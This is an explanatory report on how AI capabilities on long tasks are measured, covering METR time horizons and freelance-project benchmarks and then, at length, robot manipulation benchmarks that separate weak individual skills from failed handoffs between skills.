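The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's figures are consistently too high or too low by about as much as people's times differ from each other.

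Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the older set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do better on work that a computer can check than on work that requires judgment. METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations they scored useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar," compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

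### From tasks to whole projects

METR's tasks have clear goals and results that a program can check, but most paid work is messier. METR (2026) notes that all of its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. METR's tests also suggest that automatic checks overstate how well agents perform. In 2025, it scored agents' code with automatic tests and by reviewing the work as a whole, and the agents did substantially worse under review. Code that returns the right answer may still be hard to read, lack documentation or fit badly into the rest of the program.

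*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) applies this stricter standard to whole projects. It tests AI agents on real freelance jobs that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent succeeds at a project only if reviewers judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

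In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks from its own researchers that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

AI models generally score lower on tasks from real workplaces than on METR's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from Epoch AI, which studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that at an 80% success rate, time horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on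 its internal tasks. Naam projected the figures for METR's scale from Epoch's index, so the true ratio is uncertain.

These tests show that agents fall short on whole projects, but they don't prove that there is a composition gap, because none of them scores the component skills separately. If a project had ten equally hard parts and an agent did each one right 87% of the time, the independence baseline would be 25%, the same as the success rate OpenAI reports for its hardest type of work. A single weak skill could have the same effect, for example if an agent writes good code but can't judge whether a page looks right.

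The rise in Remote Labor Index scores is equally hard to interpret. If each project had ten independent parts, raising the success rate on each part from 69% to 92% would be enough to raise the score from 2.5% to 41.3%. Agents might also have become better at joining the parts, or at catching their own mistakes. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would also have to test the agents on the individual parts of each project, as *APIFlow-Bench* did for software workflows.

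## What happens when a robot must string together movements it has mastered?

The subgoals of a tabletop task are easy to count and score, unlike the parts of a freelance project. *LADDER*, the October 2026 benchmark that includes the carrot and the spoon, uses this to lengthen tasks one placement at a time while changing as little else as possible.

### What older benchmarks left open

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a simulated robot arm could follow five instructions in a row, such as opening a drawer and then pushing a block into it. The paper's first model completed 53.9% of single tasks but only 0.08% of the five-step chains. If failures were independent, it would have completed about 4.5% of the chains. But the arm receives each new instruction only after the simulator confirms that it has completed the last one, so it never has to split up a request, remember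 what it has done or notice that it has finished.

The other common test is LIBERO-Long, a set of ten longer tasks with at most two object placements each. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) supplied 50 human demonstrations for each task. Researchers usually train a VLA on these demonstrations and test it on the same tasks, so the robot doesn't have to recombine anything.

π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, now scores 96.2% on LIBERO-Long. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, showed that a much simpler program can score 81.4% without learning to control the robot. It finds the moments in the demonstrations that most resemble the current one and performs a blend of the movements that followed them. Zhou et al. (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found that VLAs' near-perfect LIBERO scores collapsed after small changes to an object's position or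 the wording of an instruction.

### Tasks that grow one placement at a time

*LADDER* has 145 tasks with 1 to 10 subgoals, and 138 of them have a shorter or longer version in the same scene. For example, one task uses a carrot and a spoon, and the next version adds an eggplant. The longest versions have ten objects. The robot gets the whole request at once.

The tasks fall into eight categories. In the simplest, every object goes to the same place. In others, the robot must sort objects into different places, empty one container into another, or move an object to an intermediate stop before its final destination. The rest involve returning objects to where they were before, following a fixed order, leaving certain objects alone, or telling apart objects that look identical.

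Each system made 2,024 attempts in simulation, using two robot arms, the WidowX and the Franka. Each arm had its own VLA, trained mostly on demonstrations of short tasks, with no extra training on the benchmark. An attempt succeeded only if every placement and rule held at the end.

The VLAs working alone succeeded on 85.4% of single subgoals. If each subgoal succeeded independently at that rate, they would complete all five 45% of the time (0.854⁵), or in about 98 of 216 attempts. They never completed five, and they already fell far short of the corresponding baseline at two. Dependence between failures can't explain the gap, because even in the worst case, where no two failures fall in the same attempt, 27% of attempts would succeed at that rate.

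The baseline is rough because it comes from only 96 attempts at eight tasks, which leave out many of the objects in the longer tasks.

### Removing one difficulty at a time

The researchers then added help in stages. The table pools all the simulated scenes. The independence baseline, in parentheses, is calculated from each system's own success on single subgoals.

| System | One subgoal | Two subgoals | Five subgoals | All tasks |
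|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 85.4% | 26.9% (73%) | 0.0% (45%) | 11.0% |
| Instruction split, no checking | 81.3% | 54.9% (66%) | 7.4% (35%) | 21.7% |
| Instruction split, checked by camera | 80.2% | 58.4% (64%) | 8.3% (33%) | 25.0% |
| Verifier with perfect knowledge | 80.2% | 64.7% (64%) | 11.1% (33%) | 29.6% |
| PSP-Agent (tools, no VLA) | 80.2% | 71.5% (64%) | 27.3% (33%) | 40.1% |
| GPT-Policy (tools, no VLA) | 89.6% | 86.4% (80%) | 51.9% (58%) | 62.0% |

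A vision-language model splits the instruction into separate placements, and the orchestrator moves to the next one when the gripper opens after holding something. This doubled success on two-subgoal tasks. The VLA, the objects and the table were unchanged, so a crowded table can't be the main reason for the drop in success at two subgoals. The VLA could often make both movements but could not extract them from a combined instruction.

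An orchestrator that never checks its work moves on after a failed placement and doesn't come back. On average, it abandoned 33% to 43% of all subgoals this way. When a vision-language model checked the scene by camera after each attempt and ordered a retry if needed, the figure fell to 3.4%. But success over all tasks rose only from 21.7% to 25.0%. Most attempts that had failed because the orchestrator moved on too early now failed in some other way.

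In the perfect-knowledge version, the simulator supplies the correct list of subgoals and signals when each one is done. The composition gap disappears on tasks with two subgoals. Across all tasks, though, this version scores only 4.5 points higher than the version with the camera check, so bad plans and bad checks are not the main remaining problem.

At five subgoals, this system still succeeds about a third as often as the baseline predicts, partly because of the time limit. On the WidowX scenes, the verifier keeps retrying a subgoal until the time for the whole task runs out, so one difficult object can use up the time meant for the others. In the hardest group of scenes, the robot never attempted 43% of subgoals.

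**Replacing the VLA.** The last two systems use programmed movements, such as grasping at a chosen point, and a vision-language model decides which to call. PSP-Agent uses the same vision-language model as the camera check, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and beats even the VLA given perfect knowledge. Most of that lead must come from better movements rather than a better planner.

GPT-Policy, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, stays close to its baseline at every length. It completed 39.0% of ten-subgoal tasks against a predicted 33%. The prediction is loose because uncertainty in the single-subgoal rate compounds over ten subgoals, so any prediction from about 14% to 55% would be consistent with the data. Still, there is no sign of a large composition gap, and ordinary compounding of errors seems enough to explain why this system fails more often on longer tasks.

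Both systems had the advantage of exact depth measurements in simulation. GPT-Policy costs about $4.02 in model fees per attempt, compared with $0.13 for PSP-Agent. Programmed movements do not guarantee success. TiPToP, which plans all its movements from the first picture and never checks them, scored 9.4%. Its planner found no plan for 5.2% of subgoals in one-subgoal tasks and 74.0% in five-subgoal tasks.

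### How the attempts fail

Most long attempts stall, and half of the failed ones complete no further subgoal after the first 28% of their time. When systems that use a VLA succeed, they finish on average in less than half the time allowed, so extra time would probably help little. In recordings, the VLA moves the arm aimlessly without reaching the required object. This may be because the arm starts each new movement from a position unlike those in training.

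The two arms fail differently. The Franka almost never misses a grasp, but its VLA, working alone, misplaced 15.4% of the objects it was supposed to move. Of the objects misplaced by Franka systems using this VLA, 90.8% ended up in the wrong container, compared with 13.3% of those misplaced by PSP-Agent, which uses a vision-language model to locate each object.

The researchers also tested vision-language models on still images, without a robot. The best models split 93.1% of requests into exactly the right subgoals. Tracking the scene was harder. When shown a picture from partway through a task and asked which subgoals were complete, the best model got every answer right for 70.8% of pictures, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 53.2%.

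The score combines several judgments, so it can make this skill look weaker than it is. The average task has 4.7 subgoals. If the pictures have about that many, a model that judges each subgoal correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, would get a whole picture right about 71% of the time.

In live use, the camera check was right 88.6% of the time when it reported a placement as complete, but it detected only 61.8% of completed placements. Each miss sent the robot back to do something it had already done.

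How much these errors matter depends on the rest of the system. *VoLo* (2026), which introduces one of the orchestrators tested in *LADDER*, identifies the accuracy of completion checks as a key area for improvement. In *LADDER*, the same orchestrator succeeded on about 25% of tasks, and perfect checks would have added only about four percentage points. But its only tool in that test was a VLA, while the full version can also call programmed movements. When the movements work better, bad checks matter more. PSP-Agent lost 16.2% of its subgoals by wrongly marking them as done.

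### Real robots

On a real WidowX arm, a vision-language-action (VLA) model alone completed 66.7% of single placements. If each placement succeeded independently at that rate, the model would complete about 44% of two-placement tasks and 30% of three-placement tasks, but it succeeded in only 1 of 84 attempts at such tasks. Splitting the instruction and checking by camera raised the rate to 31.0%, and PSP-Agent reached 76.2%. On a real Franka arm, with tasks of two to five subgoals, the VLA alone completed 5.6%, the version with split instructions and camera checks completed 58.3%, and PSP-Agent completed 75.0%.

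The systems ranked in the same order on the real robots as in simulation. PSP-Agent had to estimate depth from camera images on the real robots, so its lead does not depend on exact depth measurements. The evidence is thinner than in simulation, with 12 attempts per task for each system. The researchers tested PSP-Agent a month after the other two and did not test GPT-Policy.

### Is the problem the movements or the instruction?

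The VLAs in *LADDER* had mostly learned from instructions with one goal, so they may have failed at requests with several goals simply because that kind of sentence was unfamiliar.

The simulated Franka scenes can test this because π0.5 completed all 16 single placements there. The published totals imply that it put two objects into the same bin in at least seven of eight attempts. When two objects had to go to different places, it succeeded in at most 3 of 24. Both tasks take two pick-and-place movements, but only the second requires the robot to match each object with its destination. The totals also imply that π0.5 put six pieces of fruit and vegetables into one bin in four or five of eight attempts, so it could sometimes repeat a movement many times.

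π0.5 also had trouble with instructions that exclude objects. It failed all 16 attempts at two such tasks, "put everything except the red block in the bin" and a similar one with two blocks to avoid. When an orchestrator named the objects one by one, switching to the next after a fixed time, π0.5 succeeded in 56.2% of attempts.

Models that are equally good at single placements can also perform differently on longer tasks. Nvidia's Cosmos-3 completed the same 16 single placements as π0.5 but succeeded at 12.5% of two-subgoal tasks, compared with 46.9% for π0.5.

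Clutter may also contribute, because longer tasks usually put more objects on the table, but it can't be the whole explanation. Some tasks add movements without adding objects. In one, the robot moves a single spoon back and forth between a cloth and a pot for ten placements. In the category that includes this task, the VLAs alone never succeeded in 168 attempts, the verifier with perfect knowledge succeeded in 4.8%, and GPT-Policy succeeded in 43.5%. These tasks don't fully isolate the effect of adding movements, though, since taking a spoon out of a pot is harder than picking it up from a table.

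### Does practice on combinations help?

If unfamiliar instructions were the whole problem, training a VLA on two-part requests should solve it. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in simulation by taking a VLA that had learned single tasks and training it further on demonstrations of complete two-step sequences.

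The VLA then succeeded on 40.0% of attempts at sequences it had practised, 15.0% at sequences that partly overlapped with them, and 4.4% at sequences that did not overlap. The average for the two unpractised groups was 7.7%. The VLA had already seen many two-part instructions, so unfamiliarity with the form of the request can't explain the drop. It had learned particular sequences rather than a general way to follow one movement with another.

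Zhang and colleagues also gave 19 new two-step sequences to four models trained only on single tasks. The best, Motus, succeeded on 10.0% of attempts when given the whole instruction. Giving it the steps one at a time in the right order raised this to 17.4%. Also telling it exactly when to switch raised it to 19.7%, but that further gain could be chance. The other three models stayed at or below 6.1% even with the correct order and timing. As in *LADDER*, a perfect schedule did not prevent most failures, and the researchers attribute many of them to the state in which one movement leaves things for the next.

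Practice on more varied combinations may work better, as it did in the set of 64 robot tasks described earlier. Peng (2026), in *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, used existing demonstrations to create artificial ones that join known movements in new ways. VLAs trained on these succeeded substantially more often on new combinations than ordinary VLAs did. Language models benefited similarly from practising on pairs of string functions.

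Tests on real robots show how hard it is to tell what share of failures comes from combining skills. In *ATOM-Bench*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models on single skills and then gave them new tasks that needed several. Some skills were physical, such as pouring or pushing, and others concerned the instruction, such as counting or picking the object of a given color. On a Franka arm, the model π0.5 averaged 83.3% on the skills each new task required but completed only 15.8% of the new tasks. The researchers calculate that 73.7% of the failure came from combining skills, not from weak individual skills.

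That figure is probably too high. The 83.3% includes partial credit, and the calculation compares the new tasks with the average of the skill scores instead of their product, so it counts the drop expected from multiplying success rates as a failure to combine skills. π0.5 fully completed 46.2% of the physical tasks and 94.3% of the instruction tasks. If skills succeed independently, these rates give a baseline of about 41% for a new task with one physical skill and two instruction skills, well above 15.8%. Adding a second physical skill lowers the baseline to about 19%, which leaves hardly any gap. Physical skills also varied widely in difficulty, so a precise estimate would need a separate baseline for each task.

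### Linking skills with a motion planner

Another approach is to keep the VLA but use it for less of the task. *LiLo-VLA* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into two parts. A conventional motion planner first moves the robot's hand along a collision-free path to a set position above the object. The VLA then does the grasp or placement. It sees only the view from a camera on the robot's wrist, with black rectangles covering the objects that don't matter for that step.

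After each step, the system checks the result. If a grasp failed, it moves the hand back above the object and tries again. If a placement failed, it assumes the robot dropped the object and goes back to picking it up.

The system succeeded on 69% of attempts across 21 simulated tasks, with 10 attempts per task. Two VLAs that handle everything themselves, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded on 28% and 2%.

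| Tasks | LiLo-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from LIBERO-Long, steps in the order π0.5 had trained on | 78% | 83% |
| The same tasks, steps in a new order | 85% | 0% |
| Tasks with 9 to 16 steps | 44% | 0% |

π0.5 did as well as LiLo-VLA when the order was familiar. When the instruction changed the order, it often carried out the old one anyway. This is the weakness that ordinary LIBERO-Long scores hide, because they test a VLA on the sequences from its training.

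On the longest tasks, neither rival VLA ever succeeded, even though both had trained on the individual skills and received one instruction at a time. But π0.5 completed on average only 0.3% of the steps, counting from the start of the task, so it almost always failed at the first step, before it had to join any skills. The more likely causes are the crowded scene, with many objects and containers, or a starting layout that differed from training.

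An experiment that removed the black rectangles from LiLo-VLA supports this. Its success on the longest tasks fell from 44% to 0%, and the share of steps it completed from the start fell from 79% to 20%. So clutter matters in scenes like these, even though it can't explain the failures with the single spoon.

The other parts mattered even more. Without the motion planner, success over all tasks was 0%, even though the VLA still received the objects' exact positions. Without the checks and retries, success fell from 69% to 8%. In a task of about 12 equally hard steps, a robot would need to eventually complete each step about 93% of the time to reach LiLo-VLA's 44%. Retrying makes that possible even if the VLA's first try fails much more than 7% of the time, as long as a failed try doesn't ruin the scene.

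LiLo-VLA had help that the other two VLAs did not. In simulation it received the exact position and outline of every object, and the researchers gave it the correct list of steps. The comparison shows what a VLA can do when another system handles planning, seeing and travel, but it doesn't measure how well a complete robot would do without that help.

The researchers also tested it on a real Franka arm, this time with π0.5 as the VLA and cameras to locate the objects. It succeeded on 85% of attempts at eight tasks of four to eight steps, with five attempts per task. It succeeded on three of five attempts at the eight-step task with its steps in a new order. A person judged whether each step had worked, so the test avoided the errors in completion checks that slowed the orchestrators in *LADDER*.

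## When a robot fails partway, is the cause a weak skill or the handoff?

In *LADDER*, a VLA with a correct list of subgoals and perfect checks still failed most of the longer tasks, and most long attempts stalled partway. A robot can stall because it is bad at the next movement, or because it is good at that movement but can't start it from the state in which the last one ended. More practice on the movement should fix a weak skill, but it may not help with the handoff.

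### When can a skill start?

A skill is usually defined formally by a set of states from which it can begin, a control rule that chooses each movement, and a condition that ends it (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026, *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*). Two skills join reliably if the second can begin from every state in which the first ends.

In the popcorn task, the robot can put the bag in the microwave only if the door is open, and it should turn the microwave on only if the door is shut. A programmer can write these requirements down and a planner can check them. But a learned skill also has requirements that nobody wrote down. If the robot stood directly in front of the microwave in every demonstration of putting the bag in, the skill may work only from about there. Suppose opening the door leaves the robot off to one side with its arm still stretched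 out. The first skill has succeeded because the door is open, but the next one may fail.

*MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated cleaning task. A robot carrying a bin picked a can up off the floor and finished with its arm raised and turned away from the bin. The placing skill took over from that pose and could not bring the can over the bin's opening. The system's checker had accepted the pickup because the can was in the gripper.

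*Habitat 2.0* (2021) reported that separately trained skills worked reasonably well for simulated home robots, but that success fell as a task required more skills, even when a perfect navigation program drove the robot between them. Some decline is expected from multiplying the skills' success rates, so the drop alone did not show that handoffs were to blame. In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022), Gu, Chaplot and colleagues returned the whole arm to a preset position after each skill.

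*VER* (2022) gave clearer evidence by letting skills such as picking up an object also drive the robot's base. The picking skill scored 90% on its own either way, but success fell less at each step when skills were chained. A robot that could drive during a skill could correct a bad starting position.

### Changing the starting position

ManiUnit, the October 2026 benchmark from Wei and colleagues, measures how much the starting position matters. It uses 50 activities from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of simulated household chores. The researchers chose 21 types of skill and 20 moments from the demonstrations for each. They restored each moment in three versions, which gives 1,260 tests:

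- the robot exactly as it was in the demonstration
- its base moved by 8 to 12 centimeters
- some of its arm or torso joints moved, with the largest change typically about 52 degrees

They rejected any altered start that caused a collision or made the robot lose an object it needed to hold.

| Model | Original start | Base moved | Joints moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-PI | 60.1% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
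| StarVLA-GR00T | 63.5% | 51.3% | 28.2% |

Moving the robot's joints caused the 56% loss mentioned earlier, and the models lost 15% and 19% of their original success when its base was moved. On a smaller set of 186 tests, π0.5 kept about two-thirds of its success when the joints were moved, while three other models kept between 22% and 38%. π0.5 had trained on data from many kinds of robots, which may have exposed it to more varied starting positions.

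These tests show that the models are sensitive to where they start, but not how often this matters in a real sequence. The researchers chose the size of the changes rather than basing it on where earlier skills leave the robot. The first column also supports the rival explanation, that the skills themselves are weak. The models failed about four times in ten even from the original starts, which came from demonstrations in their own training data.

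Wei and colleagues also tried to improve performance on two whole tasks, turning on a radio and throwing away three soda cans. They trained one copy of π0.5 on complete demonstrations and another on the same demonstrations cut into single skills, each with its own instruction. In 75 tests of single skills, the copy trained on single skills succeeded 78.7% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the copy trained on complete demonstrations. The difference was largest when the joints had moved, at 76.0% against 32.0%.

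When the two copies were combined, the one trained on complete demonstrations drove the robot around, and a planner handed control to the other copy whenever it recognized a skill that copy had learned. Full-task success rose from 4.0% to 18.0%, reaching 24.0% on the radio and 12.0% on the cans, with 50 attempts at each activity.

The planner and the better skills were introduced together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A large shortfall also remains unexplained. If turning on the radio takes two skills, picking it up and pressing its button, a robot that succeeded at each 78.7% of the time would finish about 62% of attempts. Handoffs could account for the difference, but so could bad navigation or a planner that switched skills at the wrong moment.

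### Skills that work alone and fail in sequence

Rui and colleagues compared single skills with sequences more directly in their July 2026 study. For the same household simulator, they trained skills based on π0.5, such as driving to an object, grasping it and opening a door. They tested each skill by starting it from moments restored from demonstrations that weren't used in training. Then an orchestrator called the same skills one after another on ten household tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the camera images at regular intervals and decided whether to move on, try again or change the plan.

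Tested individually, the skills succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts (87%), including 28 of 29 grasps and all 7 attempts to open a door. In sequence, the robot completed on average only 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan. In the round the researchers analyzed in detail, 100 of 232 skill attempts succeeded (43%).

The drop from 87% to 43% probably overstates the effect of handoffs. When a robot gets stuck, the orchestrator may call the same skill again from nearly the same position, so one bad handoff can produce several failures. The sequences also used a different mix of skills.

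The researchers sorted 130 of the failed attempts by the reasons Gemini gave:

| What went wrong | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The robot reached the object, but the grasp, press or placement failed | 58 |
| The robot could not find the target or went for the wrong object | 37 |
| The robot stopped too far away to reach the object | 35 |

Only the last row, about 27% of the failures, clearly fits the case where a skill seems finished but leaves the next one unable to start. Even that row doesn't count skills that had met their own goals, because by then the check for driving already required the object to be within reach. Rui and colleagues argue that the other 95 failures are handoff problems too, since the same skills worked from clean starts. That is plausible for grasping, which almost never failed when tested alone. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of Gemini's decisions and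 confirmed 20 of 21 failures, but they did not check the causes Gemini gave.

The one fix tested was a stricter check after driving. The earlier version accepted a drive if the robot reached the right area, while the new one required the object to be within arm's reach. With the stricter check, the robot solved one of the ten tasks, the radio, up from none. It also made 99 attempts at driving, up from 74. Failures of the grasp, press or placement fell only from 61 to 58. With one attempt per task, a gain of one task could easily be luck. The stricter check detected more bad handoffs, but the robot often could not correct them.

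Rui and colleagues propose a check that depends on the next skill. The object would have to be within reach before a grasp, and the handle would have to be within reach before the robot opens a door. They have not yet tested this check.

### The case for weak skills

*Behavior-Skill* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) studied the same household activities with a different emphasis. It split 10,000 demonstrations of 50 activities into 235,492 single skills, then tested two VLAs on every skill in 500 demonstrations that the models had not trained on. Each test began from the correct starting state, so earlier mistakes could not cause a failure. Even so, π0.5 succeeded at only 48.4% of the skills in the average demonstration, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 at 42.5%.

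The failures clustered in skills that require careful contact, such as opening and closing lids, closing doors, picking things up and pouring. Both models did well at driving to an object, holding it and letting it go. They had similar strengths and weaknesses despite their different designs, so the hard skills are probably hard for VLAs in general. However, both models learned from the same demonstrations, which could also explain the similarity.

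In a separate test on 12 activities, π0.5 opened the microwave for the popcorn in 9.0% of attempts when its instruction described the whole task. It opened the doors in the hot dog and baseball cap activities 78.0% of the time. If it gets one try at the microwave, it can finish the popcorn at most 9% of the time, however good its handoffs are.

Weak skills are even more damaging because these activities are long. The average demonstration contains about 24 skills. A robot that did each one correctly 90% of the time, with independent failures, would finish only 8% of such tasks, and these models are far below 90%. Weak skills alone could therefore explain near-zero success on whole chores, without any composition gap, unless the robot gets many chances to retry.

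Tests of whole tasks can also hide what a robot can do. When washing a baseball cap, π0.5 met none of the goal conditions, but it succeeded at 80.0% of the skills when Ma and colleagues tested each one separately. In the full task, an early failure kept the robot from reaching the later skills. That failure could have come from a weak skill or from a bad starting position.

Better planning doesn't remove these failures. *MoMaStage* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model a map of which skills can follow which, and used a program to reject plans that couldn't work, such as those that required a hand that was already full. Between 96.0% and 100% of the final plans were correct. But in a simulated grocery task with 12 steps, even the best version got through the first eight in only 5.3% of attempts. With a plan written by a person and no repairs along the way, 2.3% of attempts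 got that far.

Most of the attempts that failed for good in *MoMaStage* ended because the robot pressed too hard on something, and the rest ran out of time. *MoMaStage* links the excessive force to faults in the simulated contact between objects. The force could also come from a clumsy grasp, which is a weak skill, or from a collision with something an earlier skill had moved, which is a handoff problem. The results can't show which without scores for each skill alone.

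### An experiment that separates the two

Behavior-Skill can't detect a handoff problem because every test starts from a state that a person left behind. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover how one skill affects the next. Rui and colleagues used the states that the robot's own skills left, but their system could not restore a clean state mid-run, so they could not repair a handoff and see whether the next skill recovered.

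The two studies disagree on how good the single skills are. Opening a door worked 7 times out of 7 in one study but 9.0% of the time in the other's popcorn task. Rui and colleagues trained a specialized model for each group of skills, and people reviewed the verdicts. Ma and colleagues used one model for all skills and scored it by the simulator's formal conditions. Using the higher scores as the baseline gives a large composition gap, while using the lower ones may give none.

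A better experiment runs one skill, saves the state it leaves, and starts the next skill from several versions of that state, each with one more thing repaired. The repairs should make little difference if the next skill is weak, but if the handoff is the problem, they should raise that skill's success rate to the level it reaches alone.

Zhang, Xiang and Chen did this in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (November 2026). They tested π0.5 on a simulated tabletop, trying each of 64 ordered pairs of skills ten times.

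| Starting state of the next skill | Success |
|---|---|
| Clean start, skill tested alone | 98.0% |
| Whatever the previous skill left | 14.2% |
| Arm returned to its usual position | 82.8% |
| Arm returned and moved objects hidden from the cameras | 84.5% |
| Arm returned and moved objects put back | 92.8% |

Nearly all of the loss came from the handoff. Most of it came from the position of the arm, and most of the rest came from objects that were physically in the way. After the robot opened a drawer, it failed all ten attempts to push a plate, because its arm followed its usual path and hit the drawer. It still failed every time when the drawer was hidden from the cameras, but it succeeded in all ten attempts when the drawer was closed. The open drawer caused no problems when the next skill was turning on the stove.

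Because these skills were almost perfect alone, weak skills could not explain many of the failures. Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested less reliable skills in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*. They used the benchmark from *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), where changes that earlier skills made to the scene cut average success by 34% to 67% in the simplest test. Wagh and colleagues studied ten chains of three skills, chosen because robots did especially badly on them. The skills succeeded 79% of the time alone, so robots would complete about 49% of the chains if each skill's success were independent of the others. They completed 7.6%.

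The researchers then used the simulator to repair the scene whenever a robot stalled. Without repairs, success was 9.8%. Resetting only the arm gave 13.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Resetting the arm and the drawers gave 21.2%, and resetting the arm and the other objects that earlier skills had moved gave 26.8%. Repairing everything gave 51.8%.

That last figure is about equal to the baseline, so repairing the handoffs closed the composition gap. On these chains, weak skills lowered the success rate by about 50 percentage points, and handoffs lowered it by about 40 more. Handoffs would probably account for a smaller share of the failures on ordinary chains, since the researchers picked the worst ones. The baseline is also rough, because the skills' success rates ranged from 35% to 100% alone and a robot that stalled got another try after the repair.

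The arm's position mattered a great deal in one study and hardly at all in the other, but the results don't conflict. In the simulator that Wagh and colleagues used, the arm already returns to its usual position between skills, so resetting it again made little difference.

None of ManiUnit, Behavior-Skill or the study by Rui and colleagues ran this experiment on household chores. The tabletop results suggest that the answer depends on how good the skills are. On long chores, robots that fail half of their skills even from a perfect start would gain most from better skills. As skill success rates approach 100%, handoffs account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

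### Repairing the scene

One remedy is to put the scene back in order before the next skill starts. Wagh and colleagues trained a separate skill to do this and another program to notice when the robot had stalled. They also gave the later skills some extra training, and success on the three-skill chains rose from 7.6% to 26.5%. When the robot just returned its arm to its usual position and tried again, the success rate was only 12.9%.

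Zhang, Xiang and Chen recorded the space that the arm passes through when each skill works alone. Before starting a skill, the robot checks whether anything has moved into that space, and if so, a short program clears it. The program closed an open drawer in 98.6% of attempts, while telling π0.5 to close the drawer worked once in 280 attempts.

This remedy works only when nothing later depends on the change the earlier skill made. If the robot shuts the microwave again to clear the way for its arm, it can't put the popcorn in.

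### Practising from where the last skill ends

The other remedy is to train each skill from the states in which the previous skill actually ends. Alexander Clegg and colleagues used this in 2018 to teach a simulated person to get dressed. In November 2026, Nouri and colleagues applied it to a simulated robot arm that must reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it.

Researchers trained the reaching skill until it was reliable, then ran it 500 times and saved the simulator's complete state each time it succeeded. Each practice attempt at grasping began from one of those saved states, picked at random. Once grasping was reliable, its successful end states became the starting points for lifting.

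| Skill | Tested alone | In the chain, once the earlier skills had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| Grasp | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| Lift | 98.7% | 98.5% |

The full chain succeeded in 85.8% of 450 attempts. Multiplying the skills' separate scores gives 90.7%, so the composition gap is about five points. About two of those points come from reaching, the first skill, which has no handoff before it. That leaves about three points for the two handoffs.

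Nouri and colleagues did not train a second set of skills from ordinary starting states, so they can't say how much worse the handoffs would have been without this method. The task was simple, and a fixed program closed the gripper. A single policy trained on the whole task did slightly better, averaging 91.4%, but it needed about one and a half times as much practice, and one of its 15 training runs failed completely.

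The method requires a lot of training when a robot has many skills, because a skill trained to follow one predecessor may not work after another. Ten skills form 90 ordered pairs. Nouri and colleagues leave other predecessors and orders to future work.

Zhang and colleagues, who tested VLAs on 19 new two-step sequences, tried to avoid this by training each skill from more varied starting points. They collected states, such as the positions of the hand and the objects, from near the end of successful recordings of single skills. They then trained each skill from any of those states in which it was still possible, without using any full sequences.

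When the robot received the right instruction at the right moment, this training gave 18.2% success on the new sequences, compared with 9.5% for putting the robot back in its usual position between skills and 4.2% for practising from randomly altered starts. The 18.2% is still no better than the 19.7% that Motus, the best model tested, reached without this training.

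## How often can robots complete whole household chores?

The tabletop experiments that separate weak skills from bad handoffs use chains of two or three movements. A household chore can take dozens, and the robot may also have to drive between rooms and find things. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition in simulated homes, tests robots on whole chores. The winning entry completed 12.4% of attempts in 2025 and 48.2% in 2026.

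### How the challenge scores a chore

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge had 100 chores in seven simulated homes, such as cooking hot dogs, putting away toys and installing a modem. People steered a simulated robot through each chore 200 times, and the organizers gave teams about 1,950 hours of these recordings as training data. The average recording lasts just under six minutes. According to the challenge's *call for participation*, the simulator simulates cloth, liquids, heating and cutting.

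The standard robot has a wheeled base, a torso that bends, two arms with simple grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists. Under the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules*, it may use its camera images, depth measurements and joint positions, but not the simulator's record of where objects are.

At the end of each attempt, the simulator checks the chore's list of goal conditions. The q-score is the share of conditions met, and the full-task success rate is the share of attempts that meet them all. The two can differ widely. On the chore "storing food," one system described in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) averaged a q-score of 0.8375 over ten attempts but completed the chore only once.

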